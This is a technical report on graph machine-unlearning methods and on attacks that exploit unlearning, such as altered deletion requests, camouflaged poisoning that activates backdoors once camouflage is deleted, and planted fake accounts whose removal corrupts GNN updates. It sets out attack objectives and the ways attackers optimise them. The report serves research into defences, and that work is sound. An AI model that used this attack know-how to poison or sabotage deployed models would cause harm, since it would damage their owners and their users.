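CEU (certified edge unlearning) and IDEA build on the same estimate. CEU applies it to deleted edges and is not among the 12 methods that Jain and colleagues considered. Yin and colleagues group both with GIF and list two conditions for this family. The original training must have converged, and the functions involved must be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that they cannot change faster than some fixed rate. Such conditions make it possible to put an upper bound on how far the estimate can be from the retrained weights.

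IDEA also adds Gaussian noise, which consists of random numbers, to the weights to hide the remaining error. If the unlearned weights are 0.01 away from the retrained ones, someone who knows both can tell them apart, but noise with a typical size of 0.1 makes this much harder. The noise may be one reason IDEA's confidence in its predictions differs so much from the retrained model's. Jain and colleagues object that IDEA's error bounds become large on large graphs, where retraining is slow and owners need unlearning most.

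### When the estimate overshoots

A one-parameter example, made up for this report, shows how badly the influence estimate can fail. Suppose the loss on the retained data is $\log\cosh(t)$, which curves near $t=0$ and is almost straight farther out. The deleted data contributed the term $-0.964\,t$. Training on all the data set $t$ to 2, where the slopes of the two terms cancel.

Retraining without the deleted term gives $t=0$, the bottom of the bowl. The influence estimate uses only what the owner can measure at $t=2$. There the gradient of the deleted term has a size of 0.964 and the curvature is 0.0707, so

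$$t_{\text{un}} = 2 - \frac{0.964}{0.0707} \approx 2 - 13.6 = -11.6$$

The correction has the right direction but is almost seven times too large, so it raises the loss on the retained data from 1.3 to about 11.

The error comes from assuming that the curvature at the starting point is the same everywhere. The slope has to fall from 0.964 to 0 to reach the minimum, which would take 13.6 units at a constant rate of 0.0707 per unit. But the curvature rises to 1 on the way, so the slope reaches 0 after only 2 units. If the deleted term had held $t$ at 0.5, where the curvature is 0.786, the estimate would have been −0.09, close to the correct value of 0. From any starting point beyond about 1.09, the step ends farther from 0 than it began.

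Wu and colleagues derive their estimate for a loss that is twice differentiable and strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single minimum. The example meets both conditions, so these conditions do not rule out overshooting. The loss of a GNN with more than one layer is generally not convex. Wu and colleagues note that influence functions have worked well on shallow networks but become inaccurate on deep ones, for which no general error analysis exists yet.

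Their formula for a one-layer GCN shows where small curvature comes from. For the weights of one class, the curvature is

$$\sum_{v} p_v (1-p_v)\, h_v^{\top} h_v$$

where $p_v$ is the probability that the model gives node $v$ for that class and $h_v$ is the average of the features around the node. A node with a probability of 0.5 gets a factor of 0.25 in this sum, and one with a probability of 0.99 gets only 0.0099. A model that is confident about nearly all its training nodes therefore has little curvature, although those nodes would pull back strongly if their predictions started to go wrong. The correction is longest when the deleted data have a large gradient in a direction where the retained nodes add little curvature.

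In practice, the repeated step that GIF uses can hide this problem. Wu and colleagues stop after 100 repetitions and advise a large $\lambda$. They found that $\lambda = 1{,}000$ was enough for GCNs on Cora and Citeseer, while GATs needed 16,000 or more. Their printed formula multiplies the Hessian by $\lambda$, but a large $\lambda$ helps the sequence settle only if it divides the Hessian. If it does, 100 repetitions with $\lambda = 1{,}000$ would move $t$ in the example by about 0.1 instead of 13.6, which removes the overshoot but also almost all of the unlearning. In a direction with a curvature of 10, the same settings would apply 64% of the full correction.

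Accuracy after unlearning is therefore weak evidence of how well GIF's formula works. Wu and colleagues found that accuracy rises with $\lambda$ and then levels off close to the retrained model's, which they take as a sign of convergence, but a correction that had become too small to matter would produce the same curve.

Researchers also disagree about node deletion. Yin and colleagues argue that it changes the graph too much for an estimate that assumes small changes. After they deleted 10% of Cora's nodes, GIF's F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances false positives and false negatives) was 0.75, compared with 0.81 for the retrained GCN. Jain and colleagues found no gap in accuracy on the same graph. The approximation's settings may explain part of the difference, but neither comparison tests this.

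### Reversing training on the deleted data

Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set, usually while a second term protects the rest of the model. In general form, the owner minimises

$$J(\theta) = (1-\beta)\,R(\theta) - \beta \sum_{v \in \Delta V} \ell_v(\theta)$$

The retention term $R$ is low when the model still performs well on the remaining data. The forgetting term is subtracted, so errors on the deleted nodes lower the objective. Yin and colleagues use a similar objective with one more term. Their $\beta$ is the share of nodes in the request, so larger requests put more weight on forgetting, and their $R$ keeps the vectors of well-connected nodes near their original values.

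The forgetting term has no upper limit because the loss on a deleted node, $-\log p$, keeps growing as $p$, the probability of the correct class, approaches 0. Each tenfold drop in $p$ adds 2.3 to the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to the model's score for the correct class is $p-1$, so ordinary training slows down as $p$ approaches 1. Gradient ascent instead moves $p$ toward 0, where the slope's magnitude approaches 1, so the loss gradient doesn't vanish as forgetting proceeds.

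The retention term $R$ can stop the deleted nodes' loss from growing only if $R$ rises fast enough. If the weights can move in a direction that keeps increasing this loss without much effect on $R$, the objective has no minimum, and the result depends on when the owner stops updating the model.

In the one-parameter example, the retention term is $\log\cosh(t)$ and the deleted term is $-0.964\,t$. With equal weights, the objective has its minimum at $t=-2$, as far from the retrained value of 0 as the original model was, but on the other side. If the owner gives forgetting only about 4% more weight than retention, there is no minimum and $t$ decreases without bound.

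Even a well-balanced objective trains the model differently from retraining. Retraining drops the deleted nodes' loss, so it neither rewards nor penalizes correct predictions for them. A retrained model may well predict Carla's interest correctly, because it has learned from people like her. Gradient ascent penalizes that correct prediction as a failure to forget. When Tan and colleagues used gradient ascent to unlearn 5% of the edges in Pubmed, a GCN's AUC for predicting links fell to 0.375, which is worse than guessing, while the retrained model scored 0.970.

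If the deleted nodes are unlabelled, they also have no loss of their own for gradient ascent to increase, however much their features affected their neighbours during training.

### Training a correction

GNNDelete avoids an unlimited objective by giving the corrected vectors fixed targets. As Tan and colleagues describe it, the method freezes all the original weights and inserts a new linear transformation $\phi$ after each layer. When someone deletes the edge between nodes $u$ and $v$, the transformation changes only the vectors of nodes near that edge:

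$$h'_w = \phi(h_w)$$

GNNDelete then trains $\phi$ with two losses at every layer. Deleted edge consistency (DEC) sets the random-pair target, and neighbourhood influence (NI) is the protective objective:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DEC}} = \operatorname{mean}\big\lVert [h'_u; h'_v] - [h_p; h_q] \big\rVert^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{NI}} = \operatorname{mean}\big\lVert h'_w - h_w \big\rVert^2$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the random nodes, and the brackets join two vectors end to end. The first mean is over the deleted edges and the second is over the nearby nodes. The two losses have equal weight by default. Neither can fall below zero, so training cannot improve its objective without limit, as gradient ascent can.

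Neither target comes from a retrained model, however. The random pair causes the over-forgetting that Tan and colleagues measured. For nearby nodes, the targets are the original vectors $h_w$, which GNNDelete computes with the deleted edge still in place, so a correction that matched them perfectly would preserve the information it was supposed to remove.

Because the old weights are frozen, anyone who can remove the inserted layers gets the original model back. Jain and colleagues classify GNNDelete as unable to take in new training data after unlearning. They attribute this limitation mainly to methods that add layers, which they consider poorly suited to graphs that keep changing.

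*Towards Effective and General Graph Unlearning via Mutual Evolution* (2024) introduced MEGU, which trains two modules together. A predictive module preserves the model's ability to classify nodes, while an unlearning module removes the influence of the deleted data. Each is meant to improve the other. Before training them, MEGU selects the neighbourhood that the deletion affects. Unlike GNNDelete, MEGU can take in new data later.

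MEGU does not guarantee a result close to the retrained model, but in measurements it agreed with the retrained GCN more often than most competing methods did. It is not always faster than retraining. On ogbn-arxiv, Jain and colleagues measured 20.5 seconds for MEGU and 9.9 seconds for retraining. Nearly all of MEGU's time went into preparing the graph, a step that earlier papers had left out of their timings.

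Yin and colleagues correct the nodes' vectors and leave the GNN's own weights alone. A small network $g$ estimates what each deleted node $j$ contributed to the vector of a retained node $i$, and the method subtracts the total:

$$\tilde{h}_i = h_i - \gamma \sum_{j \in \Delta V} g(j,i)$$

The factor $\gamma$ is slightly above 1, to allow for influence that travelled two steps. Nobody can observe the true contributions, so a second network tests $g$ indirectly by using its estimates to reconstruct the deleted nodes' previous-layer vectors. If the reconstruction succeeds, the estimates presumably contain what those nodes passed on. Yin and colleagues train the networks with this test, the gradient ascent term and the retention term together.

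The retention term rests on the assumption that a small unlearning request barely changes the vectors of well-connected nodes. This is plausible for a random sample of accounts, but it could fail for a small group of unusually influential nodes.

### Methods for linear models

Much of the difficulty comes from the nonlinear functions between layers. A linear GNN leaves them out. It averages each node's features with those of its neighbours a fixed number of times and then applies a single set of weights. In the chain of four users, Ana's value after two rounds of averaging is 4 whatever the weights are. The owner can therefore finish message passing before training, and then only has to train an ordinary linear classifier with a convex loss.

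If that classifier uses a squared loss, the influence step can be exact. Suppose $t^2/2$ replaces $\log\cosh(t)$ in the earlier example and the deleted term is $-2t$, which again holds $t$ at 2. The gradient is now 2 in size and the curvature is 1 everywhere, so the estimate is 0, the same value as retraining. Wu and colleagues mention GraphEditor, a method that achieves exact unlearning for linear GNNs with this type of loss.

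Certified graph unlearning, a 2022 method by Chien and colleagues, covers classification losses, whose curvature varies. It builds on a linear version of the GCN. After a deletion, the owner recomputes the averages on the smaller graph and corrects the weights with a step like the one above. A penalty on large weights keeps the curvature from falling too low, and random noise in the training objective hides an error of limited size. Because the loss is convex, Chien and colleagues can prove an upper bound on this error.

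Jain and colleagues stress that the proof also requires a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class. On Cora this means seven Hessians with about 2 million entries each. A standard classifier makes the class probabilities add up to 1, which ties the classes together in one Hessian with about 100 million entries. ScaleGUN, a certified method that Yi and Wei published in 2025, has the same restrictions, so Jain and colleagues tested the two separately.

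Tan and colleagues describe Projector, which handles several classes at once, as projecting the weights onto a subspace that is irrelevant to the deleted data. When a linear model's weights start at zero, every training step adds some multiple of the training nodes' features to them, so the final weights are a combination of those features. Projector uses this to remove whatever part of the weights the remaining nodes' features could not have produced.

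Suppose each node has two features. The only remaining node has the values (1, 0), the deleted node has (0, 1), and the trained weights are (0.5, 0.8). Only the deleted node could have produced the second weight, so the projection gives (0.5, 0). If there were a second remaining node with the values (1, 1), the two remaining nodes together could produce any pair of weights. The projection would then change nothing, although retraining without the deleted node might give quite different weights.

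The second case is probably common on large graphs. The ogbn-arxiv graph has 169,343 papers with 128 features each, so the papers that remain after a deletion can almost certainly produce any set of weights. Jain and colleagues list Projector among the methods that guarantee exact unlearning, but exact removal in this sense is not the same as retraining. In their tests, an attack that tries to reconstruct deleted edges reached an AUC of 0.60 against Projector on Cora and 0.56 on ogbn-arxiv. Against GIF, the same attack scored 0.53 and 0.50, close to guessing.

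Projector's deletions are fast on large graphs, taking 0.3 seconds on ogbn-arxiv, but its special linear GNN takes on average 100 times as long to train as a standard GCN.

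## What counts as an attack through unlearning

An attack through unlearning requires someone who arranges for a deletion to do harm. If an unlearning method damages a model when handling an ordinary request, the method is faulty, but this is not an attack. Researchers have described several quite different attacks, mostly on image classifiers, and a defence that stops one can trigger another.

### Harm that depends on a deletion

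In an attack through unlearning, the attacker plans the effect of a deletion so that, when the model's owner carries it out, the model's predictions get worse or the model takes more resources to maintain. The harm would not appear if the owner ignored the request, whereas ordinary poisoning needs no deletion. In Zhang and colleagues' formal version, the attacker's problem would become ordinary poisoning if unlearning left the weights unchanged.

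*Injection, Attack and Erasure*, by Song, Zhao and colleagues, describes a revocable backdoor, which the attacker uses and then erases through unlearning. This falls outside the definition because the attack happens before the unlearning, which removes the evidence of it.

Attacks that recover deleted data from a model also don't count as attacks through unlearning. TrendAttack tries to recover deleted edges from a GNN's predictions, using the drop in confidence that unlearning tends to cause at the two nodes an edge connected. GraphToxin tries to reconstruct deleted nodes, along with their links and some of their neighbours' data. Zhang and colleagues also cite work in which unlearning some records made a model leak more about the remaining ones. In these cases, the victims are the people whose data leaks, and the model may still predict well.

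Attacks that do meet the definition differ in whether exact retraining would have prevented the harm. Let $Q(\theta)$ measure how well a model works, for example by its accuracy. The loss between the original and the unlearned model then splits into two parts:

$$Q(\theta_{\text{orig}}) - Q(\theta_{\text{un}}) = \underbrace{Q(\theta_{\text{orig}}) - Q(\theta_{\text{retrain}})}_{\text{loss from the data}} + \underbrace{Q(\theta_{\text{retrain}}) - Q(\theta_{\text{un}})}_{\text{loss from the update}}$$

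The loss from the data occurs even if the owner retrains from scratch, because it depends only on which records remain. The loss from the update comes from the difference between the unlearned model and a retrained one. A more exact unlearning method narrows that difference but does not reduce the loss from the data.

### Requests for data that was never in the training set

Gradient ascent raises the loss on the deleted images, so it needs the images themselves. If the owner accepts them from the requester without checking them against the training data, the requester can alter them first.

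*Unlearn and Burn* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much damage this can do. The attacker starts with 10 to 100 real training images, keeps their labels, and changes their pixels so slightly that the images look almost the same as the originals. The attacker chooses these changes by tracing the gradient back through the unlearning step, so that the model will do badly on the data it should keep.

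The smaller of their two datasets was CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. After gradient ascent on 10 unaltered images, the model still classified about 87% of test images correctly. When an attacker with full access to the model altered the images, test accuracy fell by another 80 percentage points on average. The lowest accuracy was 3.6%, below the 10% expected from random guessing. These results somewhat overstate the attack's typical effect, because Huang and colleagues tried many attack settings for each set of images and kept the most damaging.

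The attack is weaker without access to the model. When the attacker prepared 10 images on a substitute model, accuracy on the retained data fell by 48 points on average, but with 100 images it fell by 4. The paper's figures conflict for an attacker who can query the model's loss but not inspect its weights. The abstract gives a test accuracy of 8.5% on CIFAR-10, but the largest drop in the results table is 38 points, which would leave about half of the test images correctly classified.

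Adding a retention term to gradient ascent did not help. The largest drops on CIFAR-10 were still between 89 and 94 points, probably because unlearning 100 images or fewer took only one step in these experiments. The retention term is almost flat at the trained weights, so it hardly changes the first step.

Huang and colleagues also analyse a simple linear model, which shows where the damage comes from. Training multiplies each record $x_i$ by its label $y_i$, which is +1 or −1, and adds up the results to get the weights. To unlearn a record, the owner subtracts its term, which is exact for an honest request. Now suppose the requester submits $x_i + \delta_i$ instead of $x_i$ for $m$ records. The owner ends up with

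$$\theta_{\text{un}} = \theta_{\text{retrain}} - \sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i\,\delta_i$$

Training never added the alterations $\delta_i$, so subtracting them leaves an error, and the attacker can make the errors from all $m$ records point the same way. If each alteration has length $\varepsilon$ and pushes the weights directly against $\theta_{\text{retrain}}$, the weights reverse direction once $m\varepsilon$ exceeds the length of $\theta_{\text{retrain}}$. The length of $\theta_{\text{retrain}}$ is at most about $\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ training records when each record has a length of about 1 and there are far more features than records. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a little over 200 altered records would make the model misclassify all the remaining records.

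*A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies a setting in which nobody is well placed to check a deletion request. A developer trains a model and hands it to a cloud service, which sells predictions and handles deletion requests. The service does not hold the training data, partly because of privacy rules, so users who want to withdraw their data upload it again.

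A malicious user can exploit this by blending material from a different task into the images, so that the service unlearns that task as well, or by moving the images toward the boundary between two classes, where unlearning them has a larger effect on the model. Hu and colleagues call the result over-unlearning, because the service removes more than the user contributed. The user only needs query access to the model.

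Retraining prevents this kind of attack. An altered image is not in the training set, so there is nothing to leave out. If the owner matches it to the original, retraining removes only an ordinary image. However, the cloud service in Hu and colleagues' setting cannot retrain because it has no training data.

### Poison that a deletion uncovers

Camouflaged poisoning succeeds when the owner deletes exactly the data requested. *Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea. The attacker adds two sets of images to the training data. On their own, the poison images would make the model misclassify one particular picture, but the camouflage images cancel their effect, so the trained model behaves normally. Later the attacker asks the owner to delete only the camouflage images. The poison images stay in the training data, and the retrained model misclassifies the picture.

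Di and colleagues give the example of a social media platform that filters out explicit images. An attacker could prepare the filter to pass one explicit picture of a politician and then wait until just before an election to request the deletion. With ordinary poisoning, the attack begins as soon as the owner deploys the model, and the attacker has little control over when that happens.

The cancellation is easiest to follow in a two-class problem with labels +1 and −1 and the loss $-y f(x)$. If the attacker adds a copy of each poison image with the opposite label, the two losses sum to $-y f(x) + y f(x) = 0$ whatever the weights are, so the pair has no effect on training. Once the owner deletes the copies, the poison has its full effect.

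A person who checked the labels would notice these copies, so Di and colleagues also designed camouflage images with correct labels, in which no pixel changes by more than 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. They chose the changes so that training on these images moves the weights toward the right answer for the target picture, while training on the poison images moves them toward the wrong one.

The attack was tested mainly against retraining from scratch. All of the harm comes from removing data, so the attack works more reliably when the unlearning method is more faithful.

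Later studies hide backdoors in the same way:

- Huang, Mao and Zhong (2024), in *UBA-Inf*, use influence functions to design camouflage for an existing backdoor.
- In *ReVeil* (2025), the attacker prepares both sets of images without any access to the owner's model.
- *BadFU* (2025) applies the idea to federated learning, in which many clients train a shared model without pooling their data. One malicious client trains on backdoor and camouflage images, then has its camouflage unlearned.

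*When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P., 2025) describes UNCLEAN, an attack that uses no camouflage. The attacker plants a weak signal across several classes, then strengthens it by having the owner unlearn clean images. These images are the unaltered counterparts of the poisoned ones, and they had been suppressing the signal.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*, object that a real user could not ask to delete images they never submitted. In their own attack, every planted image has its correct label, and the attacker asks to delete only images they contributed. One neural network generates the trigger and another generates the camouflage. To train them, the attacker repeatedly simulates the owner's training and unlearning on a substitute model.

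On CIFAR-10 they planted poison equal to 1% of the data and camouflage equal to 3%, then had 250 camouflage images deleted. They compared their attack with their own re-runs of UBA-Inf and UNCLEAN. The table gives the attack success rate, the percentage of triggered images that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. SISA is the exact method that retrains shards, and the last two columns are for gradient ascent.

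| Attack | SISA: before | SISA: after | Gradient ascent: before | Gradient ascent: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 8.9 | 89.0 | 12.7 | 87.9 |
| UBA-Inf | 14.7 | 89.3 | 17.4 | 54.1 |
| UNCLEAN, original request | 14.3 | 83.5 | 22.8 | 41.7 |
| UNCLEAN, training images only | 15.8 | 76.7 | 21.3 | 39.5 |

All four attacks work at least as well against exact unlearning as against gradient ascent, and UBA-Inf and UNCLEAN work far better against exact unlearning. Exact unlearning also leaves fewer signs that something has gone wrong. For Zhao and colleagues' attack, accuracy on normal images fell from 91.4% to 90.8% with SISA, but from 93.4% to 83.2% with gradient ascent. They report a similar fall after deleting the same number of clean images, so the unlearning method causes the fall rather than the backdoor.

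The 89% success rate after deletion is hard to explain, though. If the percentages refer to the 50,000 training images, there were 1,500 camouflage images, and 1,250 remained after the deletion. Exact retraining should then give roughly the same result as training with 1,250 camouflage images from the start. Before any deletion, Zhao and colleagues found success rates of 21.8% with 1,000 camouflage images and 12.7% with 1,500. A rate of 89% with 1,250 would make sense only if the 250 deleted images accounted for most of the suppression, or if splitting the data into shards changes the outcome a great deal. Di and colleagues' design, in which the owner deletes the whole camouflage set, gives a better reason to think that retraining releases this kind of attack.

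### Requests that make unlearning slow

An attacker can also try to raise the owner's computing costs. Certified methods track an upper bound on their error, which grows with each deletion, and the owner has to retrain when it reaches the limit the guarantee allows. In *Hard to Forget*, Marchant and colleagues (2021) poison the training data with carefully chosen noise so that deletions force a full retraining far more often than usual.

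Suppose an ordinary deletion uses 1% of the allowed error, so the owner retrains after 100 requests. If deleting a planted record uses 50%, the owner has to retrain after only two, which defeats the purpose of using an unlearning method to avoid retraining.

This attack does not damage the model, and both parts of the loss in the equation above can be zero. Retraining is no remedy because the harm is the computation it requires. The attack can't harm an owner who already retrains after every request, but only because that owner already does the full computation each time.

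### Planted nodes that corrupt the update

Zhang and colleagues' attack on GNNs also starts with planted data, but the attacker then requests the deletion of all of it, so the harm has to come from the unlearning update.

Zhang and colleagues planted nodes equal to 5% of the graph in the citation network Citeseer. A GCN trained on the resulting graph had an accuracy of 73.8%, which fell to 20.7% after GIF unlearned the planted nodes. They do not report results for a retrained model, but its accuracy would almost certainly be about 73.6%, the accuracy of the model trained without an attack, since removing every planted node and its edges restores the original graph. Of the 53.1-point loss, about 0.2 points therefore come from removing the planted nodes and 52.9 from GIF's update.

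This inference assumes that the planted nodes leave no other trace. On a real network, fake accounts might lead genuine users to add friends or change their profiles, and a retrained model would learn from those changes because they would stay in the graph after the fake accounts were removed. The experiments do not include such changes, since the rest of the graph stays fixed.

Retraining thus prevents both this attack and the one in *Unlearn and Burn*, but other defences may work against only one of them. An owner can guard against altered images by using the stored originals. This does not help against planted nodes, because they are in the training data from the beginning and the owner deletes exactly the nodes that the request names.

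### What a graph request can name

Zhang and colleagues argue that attackers on a graph have to plant their data because a deletion request gives them no data to alter. A social network user who wants to be forgotten only names an account, and the owner looks up its features, label and links. Attackers can only close accounts they control, so they cannot remove a celebrity, whose departure might do more damage.

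This rules out the attacks by Huang, Liu and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues, which depend on submitting altered data. Zhang and colleagues make the same objection to *Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which uses malicious deletion requests to put a backdoor into an image classifier. For text, they give the example of someone who asks a model trained on *Harry Potter* to forget a sentence that is not in the book. The original form of UNCLEAN would also fail unless the attacker happened to own the clean records it needs to delete.

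The restriction comes from the way the service handles requests, and an image service could work in the same way. Huang and colleagues consider one that searches its stored training images for the closest match to the submitted image and unlearns that match instead. Conversely, a graph service with a careless owner could let an attacker alter the data. GIF calculates its correction from the features of the deleted nodes. If the owner reads these from the live network, and the attacker has rewritten their profile since the model was trained, the correction will use features the model was not trained on. Zhang and colleagues do not test this, and an owner can prevent it by keeping a copy of the training graph.

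An owner can make a similar mistake with new accounts by running the unlearning update on data that was never in the training set. For example, if someone joins in March and leaves in April, a model trained in January contains nothing of theirs to unlearn.

Camouflaged poisoning passes all these checks, because the attacker asks for the deletion of real records that they own. Zhang and colleagues instead distinguish it from their own attack by saying that existing versions deal with unconnected records and need inside access to the model. The first point is correct, but the second is too broad, since the attacker in *ReVeil* needs no such access and Zhao and colleagues' attacker works with a substitute model. Nothing about graphs seems to prevent a camouflaged attack in which some fake accounts hide the effect of others.

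### Honest departures, mass departures and purges

The definition requires that someone planned the harm, which is often hard to establish because an attacker could send the same request as an ordinary user. Suppose a user with 5,000 friends closes her account because she has lost interest, and the model's accuracy falls. Part of the loss may come from having less data to learn from, which would also affect a model retrained without her. The unlearning update may add to it, since most of the methods that Jain and colleagues tested were less faithful when they deleted well-connected nodes. Nobody planned this harm, so it is not an attack, although the owner may still need to repair the model.

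Suppose a few hundred users dislike what the company does with its model and agree to delete their accounts on the same day to make the model worse. The definition counts this as an attack because they planned the effect of the deletion, even though their accounts are genuine and they planted nothing. This does not settle whether they are wrong to do it, since people may have good reasons to withdraw their data together, and each of them may have the right to do so.

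Huang and colleagues provide some evidence of what such a group could achieve. They drew 3,000 random sets of 10 unaltered CIFAR-10 images and unlearned each set by gradient ascent. Unlearning an ordinary set left an error rate of 3.8% on the retained images, and unlearning the worst set left 30.9%. They then repeated the test with exact unlearning, using 500 random sets of each size. The choice of images mattered only slightly more as the sets grew, an increase they attribute to the larger amount of missing data.

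So for small groups, most of the danger seems to come from the update. The comparison is rough, because 3,000 draws are more likely than 500 to include an extreme case. A real group would also need to find out which of its members' records do the most damage, and could choose only among those members.

An attacker can get around that limit by contributing suitable data in advance. *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (2024) studies an attack on unlearning that uses benign but unusually informative images. None of the passive poison detectors in its CIFAR-10 tests could identify these images. This case falls between a mass departure and a planted attack, because the attacker has prepared the data but there is nothing wrong with it as training data.

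In the last case, nobody outside requests a deletion. An owner who discovers thousands of spam accounts will want to remove their influence from the model. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes unlearning as a way to clean up after poisoning and backdoor attacks. *A Cognac Shot To Forget Bad Memories* (Kolipaka, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), which introduces the Cognac method, proposes it for GNNs as a further layer of defence when fake accounts and link spam have got past the filters.

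One of Zhang and colleagues' baselines resembles such a purge. They added nodes with random features, random labels and five random links each, none designed to do harm. Unlearning these nodes with gradient ascent reduced accuracy from 83.0% to 51.7% on Cora and from 71.7% to 46.1% on Citeseer. When they added no nodes and unlearned ordinary ones with gradient ascent, accuracy on Cora fell only from 84.4% to 81.8%. Unlearning the random nodes with GIF raised accuracy slightly on both graphs. An owner who uses the wrong method to remove ordinary spam could therefore seriously reduce the model's accuracy.

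This is an accident if the spammers only wanted to advertise something, but an attack if they created the accounts expecting the owner to find and unlearn them, even though the owner chose what to delete. The definition therefore does not specify who makes the request. An attacker who relies on a purge cannot control when it happens, but does not need to make a deletion request that someone could trace.

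Retraining would prevent the damage from the update in both versions of the case. It would not help if the owner had found only some of the harmful accounts. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Potion*, tested what happens when an owner knows about only part of the poison behind a backdoor. Retraining without the known part removed only 40.7% of the poison's effect, because the model learned the trigger again from the part that remained. Their proposed unlearning method removed 93.7%.

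That backdoor was active before the owner deleted anything, so it was ordinary poisoning. Camouflaged poison could be worse. If a filter caught the camouflage but missed the poison, the owner would delete what the attacker wanted deleted, and retraining would then activate the backdoor.

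## How the corruption attack on graph models works

In the attack by Zhang and colleagues, the attacker creates accounts before the owner trains the model and closes them afterwards. Neither act is unusual on a social network. The difficult part is choosing the accounts' features and links, without seeing the model, so that the accounts do little harm while they exist and a great deal when the owner unlearns them.

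### What the attacker does and sees

The attacker adds a set $\Delta V$ of nodes to the original graph $G$ and chooses their features $X_{\text{inj}}$, their links $A_{\text{inter}}$ to existing nodes, and their links $A_{\text{intra}}$ to each other. $A_{\text{inter}}$ and $A_{\text{intra}}$ are matrices with a 1 for each linked pair of nodes and a 0 otherwise. The enlarged graph is written $\tilde G$.

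The planted nodes also have labels. Someone who runs a fake account can declare any interest, and Zhang and colleagues assume that the owner trains on all of them. The attack needs this assumption because an unlabelled node has no loss of its own for gradient ascent to raise.

The owner trains on $\tilde G$, obtains the weights $\theta_{\text{inj}}$, and deploys the model. Later the attacker asks the owner to delete the planted accounts. The owner runs an unlearning method, which changes the weights to $\theta_{\text{un}}^{\Delta V}$, and the model's accuracy collapses.

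The attacker knows that the owner uses a GNN and some unlearning method, but never sees the model's weights or predictions. They do have the original graph, its features and the known labels, which they use in their calculation.

Zhang and colleagues' attacker also can't see the results of trial deletions on the real system, so they have to run all their trials on a model of their own. The image attack by Huang and colleagues, in contrast, needs many trial deletions with visible results when the attacker has no access to the weights. The attacker shifts the images slightly in a random direction and then in the opposite one, compares the losses that the model would have after unlearning each version, and uses the difference to improve the images.

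### The goals and the objective

The attacker wants the model to make many wrong predictions after the planted nodes are deleted. Until then, its accuracy should be about normal, so that the owner has no reason to look for fake accounts. The model should also keep working when other users delete their accounts. Deletion requests are frequent on a busy network, and if an ordinary one made the model's accuracy collapse, the owner could discover the problem before the attacker sent their own request.

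In symbols, the attacker chooses the features and links to solve

$$\max_{X_{\text{inj}},\,A_{\text{inter}},\,A_{\text{intra}}} \;\sum_{v \in V_U} \ell\big(f_v(\tilde G;\theta_{\text{un}}^{\Delta V}),\,y_v\big)$$

under two constraints. Each planted node may have at most $B$ links, and

$$\sum_{v \in V_U} \ell\big(f_v(\tilde G;\theta_{\text{un}}^{V_0}),\,y_v\big) \le \delta$$

Here $V_U$ is the set of unlabelled nodes, whose interests the company wants to predict. $V_0$ is a set of ordinary training nodes, and $\theta_{\text{un}}^{V_0}$ are the weights after the owner unlearns $V_0$ instead of the planted nodes. The attacker maximizes the loss on the unlabelled nodes after the malicious request, while keeping that loss below $\delta$ after an ordinary request.

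No term in this problem measures accuracy before any deletion. Zhang and colleagues rely on the link limit to preserve that accuracy, since a new account with hundreds of friends might set off a fraud detector. But the limit only makes the accounts look ordinary, and a few well-placed links could still hurt the model. The constraint on $V_0$ probably helps more. If $V_0$ is small and the unlearning method handles its deletion well, the weights hardly change, so a low loss after the ordinary deletion implies a low loss before it.

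That constraint covers only one set of ordinary nodes, but other users may request the unlearning of any set. An attacker who satisfies it for one $V_0$ has some reason to expect it to hold for similar requests, but no guarantee.

The link limit applies to each planted node but not to the real users it links to, so 100 fake accounts could all befriend the same person. An earlier attack that adds and removes links, from Zügner and Günnemann's *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (2019), has stricter limits. It caps the total number of changes and also requires the distribution of link counts across the graph to stay almost the same.

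The objective uses loss as a proxy for accuracy. Because a single node's loss has no upper limit, an attacker could in principle raise the objective greatly by making a few bad predictions worse. A user whose true interest gets a probability of $10^{-50}$ adds as much loss as 50 users whose true interests each get a probability of 0.1.

### A problem within a problem

To judge a choice of planted nodes, the attacker has to know what weights it leads to. The owner finds those weights by solving a minimisation problem. The attack is therefore a bi-level problem, in which the attacker optimises the choice of nodes at the outer level and each choice they consider sets a new minimisation problem at the inner level.

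Zügner and Günnemann had used the same form for poisoning. Earlier attacks on node classification tried to change the prediction for a single node, whereas theirs lowers a GNN's accuracy across the whole graph. Their inner problem is training:

$$\min_{\hat G}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat G)\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(\hat G)\big)$$

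$\hat G$ is the altered graph, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}$ is low when the trained model does badly.

Trying every possible change to the graph is infeasible. Even a single planted node with five links can be connected to Cora's 2,708 papers in about 1.2 quadrillion ways, before the attacker has chosen any features. Zügner and Günnemann instead treat the graph as a setting of the training procedure, like the number of layers. They write training as a series of small steps and work backward through them to compute the gradient of the final loss with respect to the graph, which measures how a slight change in each edge would affect that loss.

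In the corruption attack, the planted nodes affect the model through two successive minimisations, the owner's training and then the unlearning. Zhang and colleagues compute the attacker's gradient through the unlearning only. Their printed algorithm takes the trained weights $\theta_{\text{inj}}$ as input and keeps them fixed as the planted nodes change, although different nodes would produce different weights. This saves a great deal of computation, but the gradient leaves out part of each change's effect.

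### Standing in for the unlearning method and the missing labels

The attacker still can't solve the problem as written. They don't know how the owner unlearns, so they have no formula for $\theta_{\text{un}}$ to differentiate, and they don't know the true labels $y_v$ of the unlabelled nodes.

Zhang and colleagues replace the unknown method with gradient ascent. For any set $S$ of nodes to be forgotten, they define

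$$g_\gamma(\theta; S) = \sum_{v \in V_L \setminus S} \ell_v(\tilde G;\theta) \;-\; \gamma \sum_{v \in S} \ell_v(\tilde G;\theta)$$

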